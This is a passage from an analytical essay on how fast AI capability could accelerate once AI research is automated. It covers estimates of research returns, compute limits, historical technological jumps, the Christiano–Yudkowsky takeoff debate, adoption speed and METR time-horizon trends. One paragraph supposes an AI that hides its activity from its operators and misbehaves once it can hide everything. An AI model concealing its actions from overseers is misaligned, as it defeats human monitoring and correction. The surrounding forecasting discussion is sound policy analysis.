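| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 10 days | Just under 21 months | Just over 21 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 0.8, they take more than twelve years, even with AI doing all the research. If r is 1.5, they take a little over two years, and under the formula, all further doublings happen within the next three months.

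No real system can do that. A computer needs at least some operations to complete a task, so software can't become infinitely efficient, and some techniques run out much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can improve only twofold. As the easy gains run out, r must fall below 1, and the loop slows. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. The formula could still describe progress well for part of the way, and that could be the part that matters for governments if the limit is a thousand times today's efficiency.

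### Estimates of r, and the data behind them

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort. They measured the results of that effort using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance had fallen.

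The next table lists Ho and Whitfill's estimates alongside Tadepalli's own and an earlier estimate for computer chess that he includes in a comparison. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals for Ho and Whitfill's estimates and 95 per cent intervals for the other two.

| Field | Central r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, cost of training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
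| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly cost of use | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Earlier estimate cited by Tadepalli |

Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, language models draw heavily on ideas from computer vision, but the language-model estimate doesn't count vision papers as effort. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that replaces papers with OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022. They don't state the resulting r, but their figures give about 0.96, just under the threshold.

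Tadepalli pools four measures of efficiency and finds that the compute AI needs to do the same task falls about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07. He gives most weight to the cost of running a model because it determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. This seems a better choice than the cost of training, but the main figure comes from a small set of models over a year and a half.

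Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues warn that software and compute improved together, so some of the gains credited to better software may have needed more compute. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. So r is probably near 1, but nobody yet knows whether it is above or below 1.

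### The tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

To illustrate these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at the current pace would then take about five weeks.

In their model, r is λ divided by β, where λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The pace is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months.

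The arithmetic is correct, and the total improvement isn't outlandish. It would make software about 360 times as efficient, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But that fall took seven years, while companies were also buying far more compute.

The value of λ is harder to accept. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists normally expect a smaller gain because people duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that r is more reliable than the two parts that make it up, and they may be right, but the 17-month estimate also depends on the parts. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, as in the simpler formula above, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44.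 A government could infer from an r above 1 that progress will accelerate after full automation, but not whether the tenfold speed-up will take one year or nearly four.

The calculation could also underestimate progress, because it starts from the current pace and leaves out any sudden gain from adding millions of automated researchers to a workforce of thousands.

Better data could narrow the range considerably. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs and got an intelligence explosion in 49 per cent of them. He says this figure is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require them to report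 it. Without such a requirement, outsiders may see less over time. Field (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

### Researchers without enough compute

Most of these estimates assume that more researchers can keep producing results with the same chips. But AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a company has a million automated researchers and enough chips for a hundred experiments, most of the researchers will be waiting for results.

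How much a shortage of compute slows progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace the missing experiments. Good researchers can choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, a company can keep making up for scarce compute with more labour, but if it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing.

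In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people towards compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which would let labour replace compute quite easily.

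Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Leading models keep getting larger, so testing an idea at nearly full size takes more and more compute. When they measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, adding a million researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

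Neither result deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed much over the decade, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

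The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated researchers might find better ways to do it. Henry Josephson, a researcher at the University of Chicago, is less hopeful. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help large models most also tend to need the most compute to find and test.

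The history of AI algorithms gives some support to Josephson. Tadepalli cites a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, so a company that had stopped buying chips in 2012 would have gained very little from most of them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that make good use of more compute because they knew more was coming. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

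Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which labour can partly replace compute but each input has a fixed share in the result. They estimate compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour. When only labour grows, r is multiplied by that third, so its range falls from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6. The whole range is then below 1, so the loop fades. Chan and colleagues took the inputs for their tenfold speed-up from the same article but left out compute limits, so the speed-up is what would happen if compute turned out not to matter much.

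Even if compute limits software progress, takeoff might still be very fast for a while. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example in which the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast (32 times if compute and labour have equal weight). That ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but a regulator could still face ten years of software progress in four months. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is only twofold, which an institution might well be able to handle.

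### Tasks that AI can't do

Anthropic reported that AI did 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The remaining work may be harder to automate, however. If 10 per cent of the work still needs people and nothing else can make up for it, progress can be at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

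Tadepalli's model raises this limit by letting good work on some tasks partly make up for less work on others. Under his central assumption about how far this substitution goes, the same 10 per cent would allow research output to grow up to about 370-fold with unlimited AI labour. The difference between 10-fold and 370-fold comes entirely from this assumption. He borrows it from models of the wider economy, and nobody has measured the degree of substitution in AI research.

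In his model, the loop keeps speeding up only if AI comes to need less compute to run and also takes over new tasks quickly enough. A company whose AI needs very little compute still has to wait for people to do the remaining work. If AI learns every task but needs as much compute as before, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its automated workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks from the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 50 per cent success. He combines this with the spread of task lengths in a set of 96 software and research tasks. On his central figures, each time the length AI can handle doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, which would easily be fast enough. AI takes over tasks quickly enough in 85 per cent of his simulations, while efficiency improves quickly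 enough in 56 per cent.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a few hard-to-automate tasks must stop the loop, but it assumes that longer tasks are harder and that length is all that matters. A good scientist may need only an afternoon to decide which research direction is worth a year's work. If AI stays bad at such decisions, it could complete month-long coding projects while people still had to do the most important work. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the opposite possibility, an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions much better than any person.

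Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include hardware and the rest of the economy in their model. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. This is partly because higher output pays for more research. This route to explosive growth depends less on software alone, but people would have more warning.

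The loop might also start and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would make training only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up while AI was making the easy gains, then slow down. An official watching the early figures would have trouble telling a spurt from the start of an explosion.

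AI could also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other things. AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics, and much of AI research can be checked this way. Cunningham and colleagues think that fast progress in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than fast progress in all abilities. A safety regulator would still have reason to worry, since coding ability helps with cyberattacks, but a labour ministry might see little change.

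They also consider whether today's partly automated loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They put r at about 1, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency and adds 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points then double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

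Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in Anthropic's best model actually raised its engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. The model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be about 4 per cent a point. Both figures are averages over the whole period, so they are a poor guide to the newest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The loop was probably not sustaining itself over that period, though it may be getting closer.

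### Training takes time

A final objection is that parts of AI research take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers can't shorten it. Researchers also can't do every step at once, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many top researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, although the standard model implies that they could. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that whether an explosion happens depends on this limit on parallel work as well as on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

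Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms also make training and experiments faster. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time as before, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues add that companies can repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, though they say it is unclear how far this can go.

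The formulas above treat improvement as continuous, but in practice AI improves in steps, and each step takes time. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. His analysis shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the number of steps in a year is limited, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the steps are. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each step can be larger than the last.

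With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, the eighth, ninth and tenth doublings together take just under three months. If each new model needs three months of training, a company can stay on that path only if a single new model is eight times as efficient as the one before it. A minimum training time would give a regulator a more predictable schedule, with at most four new models a year from each company. But each model would be much further ahead of the last, so safety tests on the old model would be weaker evidence about the new one.

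## The argument for gradual progress from precedent and slow adoption

People who expect gradual progress rarely argue about r, the returns to research effort. Some argue from precedent that because technologies seldom jump far ahead of their own trends, AI's capabilities will probably grow without big breaks too. Paul Christiano argues that before anyone has an AI powerful enough to decide the future, people will be using slightly weaker AI that has already changed the world a great deal. That would give governments warning, though not necessarily much time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that businesses and institutions need decades to absorb a new technology, so the effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced suddenly. A planner could accept any one of these three arguments and reject the other two.

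### Ten large jumps

The argument from precedent assumes that large jumps are rare and that AI will behave like other technologies. The best evidence for the first assumption is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020. They collected about ninety possible examples of large jumps, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching for graphs that looked abrupt. They then looked for historical data on whatever each invention should have improved, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. Many of the examples lacked enough data to investigate, and they finished with 38 trends.

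The researchers called a jump large if it put a technology at least 100 years ahead of its previous trend, and robust if it clearly broke with that trend. The second test matters because many historical records are so sparse or noisy that almost any new point would miss a line drawn through the old ones. Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, but only 12 had one that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those large, robust jumps.

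| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
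| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
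| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month.

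*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the average trend it studied had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. If AI behaved like the average trend, the chance of such a jump in the next ten years would be about 1 per cent. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping.

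Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history. Sempere judged that 12, or 24 per cent, had a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 8 per cent, compared with AI Impacts' 32 per cent. His sample is fairer, but his judgements were quicker because he relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry. For AI, he raised his estimate to about 30 per cent over the technology's lifetime, and admitted he had no principled way to choose the number.

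### Applying the record to AI

AI Impacts applied the low base rate to AGI and was not convinced by any of the usual reasons for treating AI as an exception, though its researchers consider the question open. The study's two AI trends are consistent with gradual progress. Neither chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 nor error rates in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012 made ten or more years' progress in a single jump, although the contest included AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the current boom. But this is weak evidence, because there are only two trends and one covers only three years.

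A bigger problem is that measuring jumps in years makes them almost impossible to find in a fast-moving field. Tadepalli estimates that the compute AI needs for the same task falls about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would cut it about 9,500-fold, and a 100-year jump would cut it by a 40-digit factor. One commenter on Sempere's article considered a secret government project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million, and estimated that it would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing. AI Impacts wouldn't count that lead as a discontinuity, even though every government would want to know about it.

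The study gives good reason to doubt that AI will jump a century ahead of its trend, but much less reason to doubt a jump of two or four years.

The record also contains more precedents for sudden acceleration than for large, isolated jumps. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

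Whether a trend contains a jump can also depend on which curve the researchers expected. The navy ships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of its time rather than 400. An intelligence explosion would follow a similar curve, so a forecaster who expected one could watch it happen and truthfully report no discontinuity. AI Impacts separately answers the intelligence explosion argument by saying that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate. That was a reasonable starting point, but it carries less weight now that researchers have estimated r and put it close to the threshold.

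Observers could have anticipated some of the ten jumps by watching the right measure. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. They then crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than aircraft. Nuclear weapons were harder to predict because they relied on newly discovered physics, and it seems that scientists understood they were possible only when a huge project to build them was already worthwhile.

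A second commenter on Sempere's article objected that, with enough hindsight, researchers can make almost anything look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though engineers built several steadily improving versions, because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. For governance, the right test seems to be how sudden a change is for the people it affects.

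### A weaker system first

Christiano made his argument in the 2018 essay that contains his growth test for slow takeoff. It has three premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power.
3. Developers and investors pursue valuable AI as soon as it is worth the cost, so the slightly worse AI won't sit unused.

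Christiano argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much and training an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. The more powerful system would therefore arrive after AI had already caused upheaval. AI could still be dangerous and progress could still be fast, but most governments would have had warning.

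AI Impacts gives a similar economic reason to expect smooth progress in anything people care about. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed a certain speed, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money wouldn't. The first nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

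Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay almost line by line in a written debate with him in September 2021. He accepts the first premise but thinks it proves very little, because people can always find some precursor in hindsight. He rejects the second premise, arguing that no earlier company with 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon now has a tenth of Amazon's stock-market value, and that no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin.

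Yudkowsky also thinks small improvements can push an AI past thresholds where its behaviour changes. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it otherwise, but if it could hide everything, it would have a reason to misbehave. If he is right, the weaker system might give no warning, or a false impression of safety.

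His other example is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces on average 0.999 more and grows if it produces 1.001. The comparison with self-improving AI is fair over many cycles but misleading over a few. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula from the previous section gives about 19 months for the first three doublings when r is 0.95 and about 17 months when it is 1.05. Neutrons go through thousands of generations in a second, whereas a new AI model takes months. This supports Christiano's position, at least if r rises gradually past 1 rather than jumping well above it.

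The third premise depends on how thoroughly people have searched a field. Yudkowsky noted that the Wright brothers and the first nuclear physicists worked outside much larger industries, so heavy investment in AI in general need not mean heavy investment in the approach that turns out to matter. Christiano replied in a later session that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work, especially in fields where many people are already looking. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, to a large laboratory entering an area where individual programmers had led progress. AI now attracts far more money and attention than it did in 2021, which makes an overlooked shortcut less likely but doesn't rule one out.

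### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most important example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have very similar brains. Yet there are, in his words, no "chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon", and chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science or run an economy. Usefulness in his sense was a side effect, so it could appear suddenly. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, and would have noticed a moderately useful chimpanzee and improved it. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to language and the sharing of inventions rather than to vastly better individual brains.

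Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because the brain that humans evolved for making handaxes and outwitting each other can also design nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers might make such a change too. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo critically examined Christiano's answer and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

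Evolution shows that sudden jumps in capability are possible, but one example can't show how common they are, or whether AI developers would meet one before or after their systems had transformed the economy. Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 that training on huge datasets had given AI a broad but shallow generality that evolution never produced. Since then, language models have become useful across many fields through a long series of versions, most of them good enough to sell. So far that looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expects than like the arrival of humans among chimpanzees. Yudkowsky would reply that the important step is still to come, and nobody can yet disprove that.

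### Where the 2021 debate ended

Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for predictions they could bet on. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve gradually from a poor start and to speed up programming considerably before any catastrophe. Coding assistants have since done so. But Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so the success of coding assistants is little evidence against his view.

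They disagreed more clearly about world output. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to prevent this, but agreed that such growth would look like Christiano's view coming true. However, Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only when the world ended, and the discussion ended without a bet. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky's view led to few predictions that anyone could check in advance, and so shouldn't get credit for predicting the past.

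In another exchange that November, they did give different odds on a testable event. Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much as Christiano's. The shift is small because both men thought the event unlikely and because the forecast concerned the pace of progress more than its smoothness.

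Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed less than the tone of their debate suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If people would not or could not use AI for AI research, and then one day began to, he thought a sudden takeoff very likely, because all the postponed gains would arrive together. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if total investment in AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

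There may now be too little time for Christiano's prediction to come true. Even a four-year doubling of world output that began today would not finish until the end of 2030. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, and explosive growth follows within a couple of years, the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test. Governments might still get a warning, but only from what AI was doing inside AI companies.

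### Decades to absorb a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but slowly. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives language models as an example of invention, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and people creating simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. He stresses the gap between models and products, since a test of what a model can do doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

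People who expect gradual progress use electricity as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little money. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which meant new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing people. If AI follows the same path, a labour ministry would have decades to respond, even if the technology improved suddenly.

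One objection to this argument is that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that headline figures exaggerate the speed of adoption. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This is a good point about 2024, but the hours people spend using AI are a poorer guide to how much work it does when AI agents can work for hours without supervision.

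*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* was published in September 2025, partly because the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 had made many readers more sympathetic to the thesis that AI will change society gradually, over decades. The guide describes this reaction as strange, since one product should hardly change anyone's view of the next few decades. By the same standard, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute the thesis. But if individual releases count for so little, the thesis is hard to test in the time a government has to decide, unless its supporters name a rate of adoption that would prove them wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the original essay has remained popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may well want that, but the history of electricity is just as relevant either way.

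Scott Alexander takes a position in between. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25 per cent chance that the diffusion gap, the time from AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs, will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the computer in nearly every way, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage.

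The gap could be much shorter because AGI could help with its own adoption. A firm that bought computers needed technicians, security experts and training courses, but a firm that bought AGI could have it do all of that work. Regulation accounts for almost all the probability Alexander puts on a gap of more than ten years. He doubts that it will hold everything back, since many jobs need no government approval and success in those would help win approval elsewhere. He points out that even Waymo, the driverless-car company, faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. His ten-year median is a rough guess based on one precedent, but it allows for both the speed of AI's early growth and the slowness of most institutions.

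Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow an AI company's own research. The company builds the model and the tools and employs the people who use them, so it doesn't need outside customers or regulators to agree. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with little supervision has risen within months, a much faster change than the electrification of factories. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI early but expect AI to transform the physical world very late. If AI can speed up its own development through software alone, it could become vastly more capable in that interval, while ordinary businesses were still working out how to use older models.

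Limits on compute may slow the loop inside companies, as the previous section explained. In Cotra's version of a slow takeoff, the loop becomes strong only after AI and robots can automate the physical side of AI production as well. Companies would have to build factories and equipment, so slow adoption would delay the growth of capability, and outsiders would see that growth coming. Even then, she expects the world to go from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. If the loop does not depend on physical production, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports gradual effects on jobs and output but does not establish how fast capability will grow.

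Slow adoption also weakens Christiano's argument. He expects slightly weaker AI to transform the economy before the decisive system arrives, which can happen only if businesses adopt the weaker AI quickly. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2021, pointing out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little when approval takes so much longer. If Alexander's median estimates are right, most offices would still be adapting to human-level AI when superhuman AI appeared, and a government waiting for signs of economic upheaval might have seen only the beginning of it.

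## What trends in measured capability show

A government can track AI's capabilities rather than wait for economic upheaval. Most benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show a long trend, so researchers have instead estimated how long a task AI can complete or combined many benchmarks into one index. Both measures show progress speeding up around 2024. It is much less clear whether progress is still accelerating, or whether the same trend holds for ordinary work.

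### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

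P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80 per cent.

The two horizons can be far apart. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at 14 hours for 50 per cent success and one hour for 80 per cent. Those figures imply a k of about 0.53, so doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only about 44 per cent. With a curve that shallow, a small error in the measured success rate causes a large error in the estimated horizon. If the model's true success rate on 14-hour tasks were 60 per cent instead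 of 50, its horizon would be about twice as long.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a human expert would need for the task, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

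### From seven months to about four

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated that the best model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many tasks that take people a month within five years.

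In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised its estimate, putting the doubling time at about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. METR updated the chart again in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The table combines Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra with earlier ones from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

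| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the faster pace to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

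Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't explain the acceleration, because leading models progressed more slowly where the steps were easier. They took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, mostly within the easy range, and only 14 more to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

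### Why the longest horizons are poorly measured

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its suite contains some tasks the model usually completes and some it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

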